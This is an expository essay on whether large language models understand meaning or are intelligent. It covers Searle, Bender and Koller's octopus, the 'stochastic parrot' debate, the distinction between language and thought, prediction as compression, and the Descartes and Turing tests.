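In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to match the characters by their shapes and passes back other characters, which read like a native speaker's answers. The person understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule. Critics replied that the whole system of person, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and would still not know what any character meant.

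Searle's argument applies to every computer program, whatever information it receives. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower one about systems that learn only by predicting text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It rests on four definitions:

- **Form** is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds.
- **Communicative intent** is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, and it concerns something outside language.
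- **Meaning** is the relation between the two. Formally, it is a set of pairs (e, i), in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i.
- **Understanding** is the process of getting from e to i.

Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays the same in every context. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is a claim about temperature, but the speaker may want someone to close the window. A listener infers that intent from the standing meaning by using knowledge of the situation and the speaker. A model trained only on text is given expressions but never the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it can learn neither the intents nor the standing meanings, however much text it processes.

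They illustrate this with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
2. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since such messages only need to fit together.
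3. A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because A supplies the meaning.
4. A bear attacks. A has a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. To help, the octopus would have to connect the words to real objects and think of something new, and it fails.

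The story combines a definition of understanding with a prediction that the octopus will sooner or later give itself away, because people keep talking about new things and no one can memorise a reply to all of them. The prediction has aged badly. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's chatbots give sensible advice. That doesn't refute the definition, since a system could give excellent advice about bears and still, by this standard, not understand "bear". Bender and Koller accepted this kind of consequence, writing that if programs learned to translate accurately from text alone, that might simply mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

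In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without ever showing it what any of them does when it runs. They then ask the model to run one. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data lack what the model would need, and say that this is their point. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

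That concession matters because ordinary text is full of similar material, such as recipes that describe what happens to dough in an oven and novels that describe what people do after an insult. A definition of meaning can't settle whether a model can use such passages without special equipment, because that depends on the model.

Bender and Koller also appeal to the way children learn. Babies from English-speaking homes can learn to tell the sounds of Mandarin apart after brief contact with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn the name of an object when they and an adult are both attending to it, but not when a voice behind a screen says the word. These findings show that children need other people to learn a language, but a machine may not, since it learns differently and from far more text.

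### Meaning from relations among words

The main philosophical reply is that words get much of their meaning from one another. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus story assumes a word's meaning depends on its reference, the thing in the world it picks out. But "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" are both meaningful, even though the first picks out no object and the second picks out nothing that exists.

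Even the names of ordinary objects are hard to define. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. You would recognise each of these as a stamp, though you have never considered most of them. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that this is because you know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its connections to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". So when credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

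These examples count against the octopus story more than against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Bender and Koller allow communicative intents to concern abstract or imaginary worlds, so their definition covers a word like "justice". But they deny that a learner can discover the connections between words and intents from text alone.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn concepts from text alone, because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from measurements of how the moon moves, because gravity causes that movement. Similarly, a learner might work back from sentences to the concepts that produced them. Colour is a good test, since a text-only model has never seen any. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which such a model's representations of colour words recovered key features of how colours are arranged, and another in which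 LLMs needed only a few examples to match their own arrangement to the real one. Someone blind from birth can likewise know that orange lies between red and yellow.

This is partial support, and Piantadosi and Hill claim no more. They agree that the octopus could not pick out a coconut and that experience of the world would enrich a model's concepts. But people spoke meaningfully about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, so it is possible to have a concept while missing part of it. Piantadosi and Hill also conclude that if meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, researchers cannot determine it from the training data or objective and have to examine the states themselves.

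In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, a model only has to master the links between "justice" and "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words to use it correctly. But Mańczak also compared words to mathematical statements. Most can be defined through others, but a few have to serve as axioms, or the definitions would be circular. A text-only model has nothing outside the text to attach those few words to, so Bender and Koller's octopus problem still applies to them. Borchmann answers that it makes no difference whether the model understands as people do, just as no one asks a calculator to understand 1 + 2. That defends the usefulness of LLMs and their value to linguistics, but it does not address whether they understand, which is what Bender and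 Koller asked.

Researchers disagree about whether language models understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Their paper is mainly about the risks of large models, such as biased and undocumented training data. They also argue that people find a model's output meaningful because readers of any text automatically imagine a writer, including what the writer believes and wants to get across, even when there is none. The coherence of generated text is therefore "in the eye of the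 beholder". They describe the model itself as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

By 2026 the phrase "stochastic parrot" had become what Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls "an increasingly contested analogy", and two of its creators published updates: Margaret Mitchell, who writes about what people infer from fluent text, and Bender. In a Medium post of May 2026, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender explained that the phrase is a description and not a testable hypothesis. Bender had similarly called it "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand, in an earlier interview with WHYY, *Artificial voices sound like us*.

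Parts of the 2021 passage can be tested. Experiments on world models investigate the claim that generated text does not rest on "any model of the world". The passage also implies that models join together sequences they have seen. A study of GPT-2 found that the sequences of up to four words it generated often occurred in its training data, but most of those with five or more words were new.

Bender answers such findings by saying that new output is remix. The GPT-2 study counts against this claim if the remixed pieces are long passages. If they can be single words, almost everything people write is also remix, so the term doesn't distinguish a model from a human author.

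Bender also granted in May 2026 that models trained on images as well as text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding, though in a very thin way. This is consistent with the original argument, which covered only systems trained on text and allowed that pictures might supply some of what those systems lack. Many current chatbots accept pictures, so the definition no longer supports flatly denying that they understand, and the disagreement is now about how thin their understanding is.

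### Can text mean something if nobody meant it?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a stronger conclusion, which doesn't depend on whether a model has had contact with the world. They argue that words have a definite meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that LLMs lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an ambiguous sentence has a definite meaning only if the speaker intends one. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she intends. If she thinks she sees an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She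 was wearing her red glasses," the speaker's intention determines which woman "she" and "her" each refer to. If an LLM produces this sentence without any intention, there is no fact about which woman it describes as wearing the glasses or whose glasses it means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and what it does mean depends on which conventions the speaker is following.

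The intentions don't have to be conscious. A speaker intends to say that a bat is stuck if a thought about a bat, made up of the relevant concepts, explains why the speaker produces those words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for several reasons that nothing like this happens in an LLM. One is that the model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment.

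That is true only of the vector a transformer starts with. Attention then changes the vector to fit the context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) points out that a transformer represents "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". By the time a model predicts the next word, "bat" can have quite different vectors in a text about caves and in one about cricket, and those vectors influence what the model writes. This removes one reason for ruling out that an LLM has intentions, though it isn't enough to show that it has them.

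Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a set of vectors could still stand for anything, since the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen have proposed a way to settle what the words stand for. In their example, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. The name she uses refers to Peano because she got it from a community that uses it for him. LLMs also get their words from such a community.

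Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention would have to be slight and unconscious, and they admit that they have no clear argument either way about whether LLMs have it. The very strong conclusion that nothing an LLM writes means anything therefore depends on whether a model can have such an intention.

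Even if the conclusion is right, its practical consequences are limited. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what LLMs write. Similarly, people can learn a tree's age from its rings, which have no intentions either.

### Good at language, not necessarily good at thinking

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues start from the assumption that LLMs are very good at language. They warn against inferring that a system must think well because it writes well, and against inferring that it can't really have learned language because it thinks poorly.

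To avoid both, they separate two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "a beautiful five days" is correct although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

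Evidence that language is distinct from thought comes from studies of the brain. Certain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, respond reliably when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code or think about someone else's state of mind. Stroke patients with global aphasia lose nearly all of their language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people can think without it. They added that language can also be intact when thinking is impaired, since some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently.

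LLMs do very well on the formal side of language. A bigram model can learn that "keys are" is more common than "keys is", but it can't handle "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with a noun seven words back. LLMs usually get such agreement right, even in nonsensical sentences. They also accept certain constructions that occurred only 58 times in 7 billion sentences. One network trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86% on a test of grammar, compared with 89% for people.

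Mahowald and colleagues found functional competence much patchier. For example, models could use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but when told that the syntax had improved, they had trouble concluding that the semantics had too. That assessment dates from April 2024, and LLMs have since proved new mathematical results. Their framework allows for this. They say that people use language to convey much of what they know and how they reason, so a model can learn some of it from text, but they doubt that next-word prediction guarantees that it will.

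The brain evidence shows that fluency and thought can occur separately, so fluent text alone is weak evidence of thinking, but it doesn't show that LLMs are fluent without thinking. The brain's language areas can leave arithmetic to other areas, but a model that has to predict the end of "17 × 24 =" has nothing outside itself to do the arithmetic. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds the objection that even if adults use separate brain mechanisms for language and thought, the two may not have developed separately, and language may influence thinking in ways that studies of aphasia don't test.

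In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) thinks that LLMs now use language rather than only reproduce its form. Many linguists test whether a model can analyse sentences as their theories do. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't diagram a sentence either but is still a highly competent speaker. He judges competence by what someone can do with language, such as work out what others think or persuade them to cooperate. He thinks that calling LLMs "stochastic parrots" insults the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week, since it implies that they can't tell competent language from parroting.

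The number of users is weak evidence that models understand, because people also attributed understanding to ELIZA in the 1960s. Lupyan's informal experiment is more informative. He asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Other participants rated both sets as about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell them apart. Writing such sentences requires separating grammar from meaning, which should be hard for a system that merely strings together likely words. Base models did struggle with it, and the ability seems to appear after a little further training. However, the experiment tests skill with sentences and is weak evidence about the reasoning that Mahowald and colleagues found uneven.

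### A library that can answer questions

Alison Gopnik has said that asking whether an LLM is intelligent is like asking whether a university's library is. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think the debate about intelligent machines starts from a mistake. The market price of wheat, for instance, combines what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat into one number. People don't conclude that the market is a mind, even though the price can be more accurate than any one buyer or seller.

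Gopnik distinguishes passing on knowledge from discovering something new, which young children do constantly by exploring. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik described an experiment in which people and LLMs had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which is closely associated with compasses but no use for this task, and a teapot, which is unrelated to drawing but has a round base you can trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the LLMs of the time chose it less often. This result fits the view that LLMs rely on which things people mention together. But the models tested are now several generations old, and a gap in scores is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because the next model may close it.

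The hardest question for this view is whether a catalogue can produce a conclusion that isn't in any of the books it lists. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that researchers had reported in one group of medical articles that fish oil makes blood less thick, and in another that people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. All the information he needed was already in the library, but someone still had to connect it. If an LLM can make such a connection by itself, it does something that no catalogue does.

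Neural networks can at least infer things their training data leave out. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes using methods related to those of LLMs. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. New mathematical proofs are more direct evidence, because language models produced them and no book contained them.

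Farrell and colleagues could reasonably reply that social technologies also produce new information. A market, for example, sets a price for wheat that no trader knew beforehand. But this reply gives up the comparison with a library, and with it the main reason for thinking that LLMs only pass on what people already know. It also leaves open whether LLMs are intelligent, because "cultural technology" describes the role a system plays in society, while "intelligent" describes what it can do. One thing can be both, as when an intelligent teacher passes on culture.

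### Where these views conflict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University, and it answers, "You can take the F from Roosevelt Avenue and get off at West 4th St." Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who use this example, would say that the chatbot has told the user nothing. On their view, the user has read a meaning into a string of characters, and that meaning happens to be true. Mahowald and colleagues would count the answer as an ordinary English sentence and ask whether the chatbot could still find a route if the F train stopped running. Farrell and colleagues would say that the answer passes on what many New Yorkers have written about their subway, and that the useful questions are how reliably it does so and who benefits.

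The sharpest conflict is over the meaning of words. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper that calls for more nuance in the debate, likens Mahowald's distinction to Bender and Koller's and places LLMs on the side of form in both. But Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, as part of formal competence, because the brain's language areas deal with both. On their account, LLMs have learned a good deal about meaning but may lack general knowledge and reasoning. Bender and Koller, by contrast, hold that a model trained on text can't learn even the standing meaning of a word.

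The library comparison also fits badly with the claim that LLM output is meaningless. A library is useful because its books have meaning, which comes from what their authors meant. If that meaning reaches the reader through an LLM, Mandelkern and Linzen are right that words can keep their meaning without a new intention behind them. If it doesn't, the chatbot's output is more like tree rings that happen to look like English than like the books in a library.

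The views also differ in what could prove them wrong. Better reasoning by models would change Mahowald's verdict, and regular discoveries made with little human guidance would weaken the library comparison. Neither would change the view of Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that even a correct proof of a famous conjecture would be only a string of symbols until a mathematician read it.

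## The case that predicting text well takes intelligence

Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, accept that LLMs predict the next word. They deny that this counts against intelligence, because they think accurate prediction requires understanding.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in March 2023 that the better a network predicts the next word, the more of the text it understands. He was speaking with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, transcript edited by Alan Thompson, 2023). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the culprit's name is ____. Predicting that word reliably requires working out who did it.

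People write about events, objects and motives, so these affect which words they use. *AI Opener* (2023), NVIDIA's report of the conversation, quotes Sutskever as saying that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". On this view, a system that keeps getting better at modeling the statistics of text will eventually have to represent the events, objects and motives that shape them.

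Hinton put it more bluntly that October in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023): "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." To show this, he typed a riddle into GPT-4. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, since painting them would waste resources. The answer is sensible, but one riddle is weak evidence for Hinton's claim, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on more than prediction. In a radio interview the same year, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he told the journalist Joshua Rothman that a writer looking for the next word draws on more or less everything they have ever learned, and so is "just an auto-complete device" too.

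Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. In another 2023 interview, quoted on the blog New Savanna, Sutskever rejected the assumption that a system that predicts what people write will be no more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, such as "7,387 = 83 × 89". The person who wrote the page picked 83 and 89 and multiplied them. A predictor sees 7,387 first and has to find its factors, which is much harder, and the difference becomes enormous with numbers hundreds of digits long.

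### How far shortcuts can go

These examples describe what a perfect predictor would need. Real models are imperfect, and they can improve their guesses in cheaper ways.

Suppose the detective novel has twelve suspects. A model that has only identified their names can give each a probability of 1/12, so its surprise at the right name is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If it has also learned conventions of the genre, such as that the first suspect is usually innocent, it might give the culprit 1/4 and reduce the surprise to 2 bits. If its training data included a review that gives the ending away, the surprise could be close to zero. It would also be close to zero for a model that solved the case, so a good prediction doesn't show whether the model solved the case or had seen the ending.

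Solving the case also makes very little difference to a model's score, so a model could score extremely well without ever solving a mystery. The score is the prediction loss averaged over all tokens, and a novel may have 100,000 of them. Going from an even guess among twelve suspects to certainty lowers the total loss by 3.6 bits, or less than 0.00004 bits per token.

A model can predict data almost perfectly without learning the rule that produced it. With enough data, a Markov model predicts Shalizi's coin sequence more accurately as its window grows, but only by adding more and longer special cases. It never learns the simple rule that 1s come in blocks of even length.

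A shortcut such as knowing the conventions of detective fiction helps predict only detective fiction, while the ability to keep track of who knows what helps predict novels, court reports and family quarrels on internet forums. Each use improves prediction only slightly, but the improvements add up over a large body of text. Training therefore gives general skills some advantage over shortcuts, though it doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire those skills.

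Shalizi also defends next-symbol prediction against the complaint that it covers only one step. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If "slept" has a probability of 1/4 after "the dog", and "soundly" has a probability of 1/2 after "the dog slept", then "slept soundly" has a probability of 1/8. A predictor that gives the right probabilities for every next symbol, and can update its own state after each one, therefore gives the right probabilities for continuations of any length. Shalizi calls this "a very powerful goal" and adds that we could learn a lot about the structure of the process behind the data from the smallest predictor that reaches it. He leaves open whether LLMs come close.

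### Prediction as compression

Sutskever had believed since OpenAI's early days that a network would discover the hidden structure of its data if it learned to compress that data well enough. An early sign came from a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, even though no one had labelled the reviews. Satisfied and dissatisfied customers use different words, so telling them apart helps the network predict the next character.

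The link between prediction and compression comes from Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948. It says that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. Suppose the next word is "dog" with probability 1/2, "cat" with 1/4, and "bone" or "fish" with 1/8 each. A code that ignores these probabilities needs two bits per word. A better code writes "dog" as 0, "cat" as 10, "bone" as 110 and "fish" as 111. Its average length is

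1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

which is exactly the entropy, so no code can beat it. Each word takes −log₂ P bits, the same quantity as the surprise. If someone mistakenly believed that "fish" was the common word and "dog" a rare one, and swapped their codes, the average would rise to 2.5 bits. Wrong predictions make the file longer.

Real probabilities are rarely neat fractions like these. A method called arithmetic coding handles any probabilities by giving every text its own section of the line from 0 to 1:

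1. The first word selects a section as wide as its probability. "Dog" might get everything from 0 to 0.5.
2. The second word selects part of that section in the same way. If "slept" has a probability of 1/4 after "dog", it might get everything from 0 to 0.125.
3. At the end, the program writes down a binary number that identifies the final section. Here three bits, 000, are enough.

The decoder runs the same model, reconstructs the same sections and recovers the words, much like the identical twin in Shannon's guessing game. The compressed text is at most about two bits longer than −log₂ of the probability of the whole text. Reducing a model's prediction loss therefore also makes it a better compressor.

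*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, compared with 32.3% for gzip and 23.0% for LZMA2, a stronger program of the same family. Its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have memorised some of the text. Its results on pictures and sound were more surprising, because it had learned almost entirely from text. It reduced fragments of photographs to 48.0% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, although PNG and FLAC are designed for images and audio. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs larger.

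Chinchilla must have found patterns at the start of each fragment and used them to predict the rest. This shows that learning to predict text can produce a more general ability to find patterns. But PNG, which no one would call intelligent, also exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Large language models are by far the most effective text compressors, according to *Know Your Limits* (2025). That depends on whether the model's size counts, because unpacking the file also requires the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed version of a billion-byte Wikipedia file 140 times larger than the original. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of this overhead. A network with 163 million parameters keeps learning as it compresses the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning, so the final parameters never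 have to be sent. The Wikipedia file shrank to 105.39 million bytes, or 10.5% of its original size, including everything needed to unpack it.

That is close to Chinchilla's rate, with a network about 430 times smaller. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chinchilla had to handle the text in separate 2,048-byte pieces, while He's network could learn from the whole file. Still, few people would expect a network that small to solve Hinton's riddle, so compressing one kind of text well isn't enough to show broad ability.

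Predicting and compressing are also not exactly the same skill. Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve order, so that texts in alphabetical order stay in that order after compression. The equivalence fails for other compressors if one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. For example, suppose a line gives 7,387 followed by its prime factors, 83 and 89. A compressor that sees the whole line can store only the factors and let the decoder multiply them. A predictor has to use bits to encode 7,387 first, and then must either factor it or use more bits to encode 83.

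### Would any good compressor do?

Gzip is also a text predictor by the same mathematics. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) used it to generate text by searching for the continuations that added least to the size of a compressed file of Shakespeare. The output had the layout of a play, with speakers' names in capitals, and included the line "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Delétang and colleagues also used gzip to complete photographs from the left half of each row of pixels. Neither gzip's pictures nor Chinchilla's were coherent, but gzip's were much noisier.

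Standard gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes of text, so its failures are weak evidence of what the method could do with more memory. Shalizi has proposed building a Lempel-Ziv compressor as large as an LLM, which would remove that limit. The algorithm repeatedly adds to its dictionary the shortest next piece of text that isn't already there. It splits "abababa" into a, b, ab and aba, and each longer entry is an earlier one plus one letter. As the text repeats itself, the entries grow and the code gets shorter relative to the text.

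If the giant compressor matched an LLM's loss but wrote nonsense, Sutskever's argument would need a further condition about how a system predicts. If it matched the loss and also answered questions sensibly, exact matching would be enough for abilities that people now attribute to understanding. If its loss stayed far higher after processing the same text, that would support a modest version of Sutskever's claim, that matching strings alone cannot reach an LLM's loss with the available text.

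The last outcome seems the most likely. The dictionary records exact sequences, so storing "the dog ate" doesn't help it predict "the dog devoured". The proof that Lempel-Ziv eventually compresses as well as possible assumes an unlimited supply of text from a source whose statistics stay the same, and long passages hardly ever recur. The gap between LZMA2 and Chinchilla also suggests this outcome, but LZMA2 started without any English text, while Chinchilla had already been trained on a large part of the web. Only Shalizi's experiment would compare the two methods on equal terms, and even that would need a base model to be fair, because Shalizi expects a giant Lempel-Ziv compressor to be harder to train on human feedback.

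### Pachocki's claim about the source of intelligence

In his November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI's seemingly separate techniques for separate skills are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He therefore wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's own figures from the post to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

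Pass cites independent support for part of this, a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which the models that compressed text best also tended to score best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the same OpenAI figures suggest that better prediction doesn't explain all of the improvement in models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked at models whose parameters anyone can download. He estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best of these models did overall.

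Pachocki can answer that later training only draws out abilities that prediction created. If so, loss would measure those underlying abilities, not the performance of the finished model. But this answer needs evidence about what base models can already do, since a flat loss curve is equally compatible with later training that adds new abilities. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Falling loss is therefore a sign that a model is improving, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

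### What shaped a system and what it does

Kelsey Piper's readers had objected that LLMs remain next-token predictors however much training follows. The blogger Scott Alexander answered them in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Alexander thinks they confuse the process that shaped a system with the thinking that resulted from it. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring whatever led to survival and reproduction. Yet someone who works out a sum isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use the same brain to decide on celibacy. Similarly, next-token prediction may have shaped a model that does arithmetic by following the rules of arithmetic. Alexander sets people and LLMs side by side at several levels:

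| Level | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning process | Predicting what the senses will report next | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | Knowledge of the world and ways of reasoning | Probably a world model |
| Underlying machinery | Patterns of activity in brain cells | Patterns of numbers in a network |

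The bottom row can look strange in both columns. Alexander cites one study that found Claude using spiral-shaped patterns to track its position in a line of text, and another that found ring-shaped patterns in the brain cells that track location.

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a different set of levels for explaining what a system does now, whatever its origin. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry it out. A shop's till and a customer with a pencil both add up prices, so they match at the computational level, but they use different procedures and materials.

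In Marr's terms, "it predicts the next token" describes an LLM's task, which is the computational level. Alexander's analogy is weak here because a person doing a sum isn't reproducing at the time, but an LLM produces probabilities for the next token every time it runs. Prediction is therefore its present task as well as part of its history. Marr's scheme also helps repair the analogy, because a task doesn't determine the procedure used to do it. The best prediction after "17 × 24 =" is 408, and a system can get it by multiplying or by having seen the answer before.

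So Alexander's argument removes an objection to intelligence in LLMs without showing that they have any. Evolution produced jellyfish as well as mathematicians, so we can't tell how intelligent a product of optimisation is without examining it.

Alexander also makes the bolder claim that people are predictors in much the same sense as LLMs. This claim relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and adjusts its connections when the predictions fail. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain the theory explains. Surprising sights and sounds produce stronger brain responses, but other theories also explain this, and the evidence is mixed on whether separate cells signal predictions and errors. If the theory is wrong, the second row of the table no longer matches, but the comparison with evolution still holds because it requires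 only that people evolved.

Even if the theory is right, people can also act to change what they sense next. A child who watches a barometer may learn that the needle drops before rain. The child can also push the needle down on a dry day and discover that it doesn't cause the rain. A model in pretraining can't act on anything or affect which text comes next.

Sutskever's partial answer is that a network that reads trillions of words can pick up much of the information people get from their senses, only more slowly. People hear about a billion words in a lifetime, by his estimate, so they badly need their other senses. He calls this an "exchange rate" between sources of information and denies that learning from text puts any facts completely out of reach. His example is colour, but the point extends to action, because text contains laboratory reports, repair manuals and other records of what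 happened when people tried things. A model can learn from those experiments, but during pretraining it can't run its own to settle a question that nobody has written about.

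## The case for judging intelligence by performance

People who argue from next-token prediction infer what a system can do from how it was made. It is more direct to look at what the system does. People already judge one another this way. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant can reason gives them a problem to solve. The idea of testing machines like this is older than computers, and it began as part of an argument that no machine could pass such a test.

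### Descartes and Turing on conversation

In 1637 René Descartes proposed two ways to tell a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was to talk to it. Descartes thought a machine could never answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can, though it might utter words in response to touch, asking what you wanted when you touched it in one place and crying out in pain when you touched it in another. The second was to test it on many kinds of tasks. A machine might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but he expected it to fail at others. He thought reason works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action and could never hold enough of them.

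Descartes looked for breadth, and did not count excellence at a single task as a sign of reason. He was confident that machines would fail his test because he guessed that they would need a separate part for each reply. That guess was wrong about LLMs, which use the same parameters to produce every reply. Someone who accepts the test but rejects the guess has to take seriously any machine that passes.

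Alan Turing described a game of typed conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A man and a woman in another room answer an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Then a computer takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, a judge has to tell a computer from a person.

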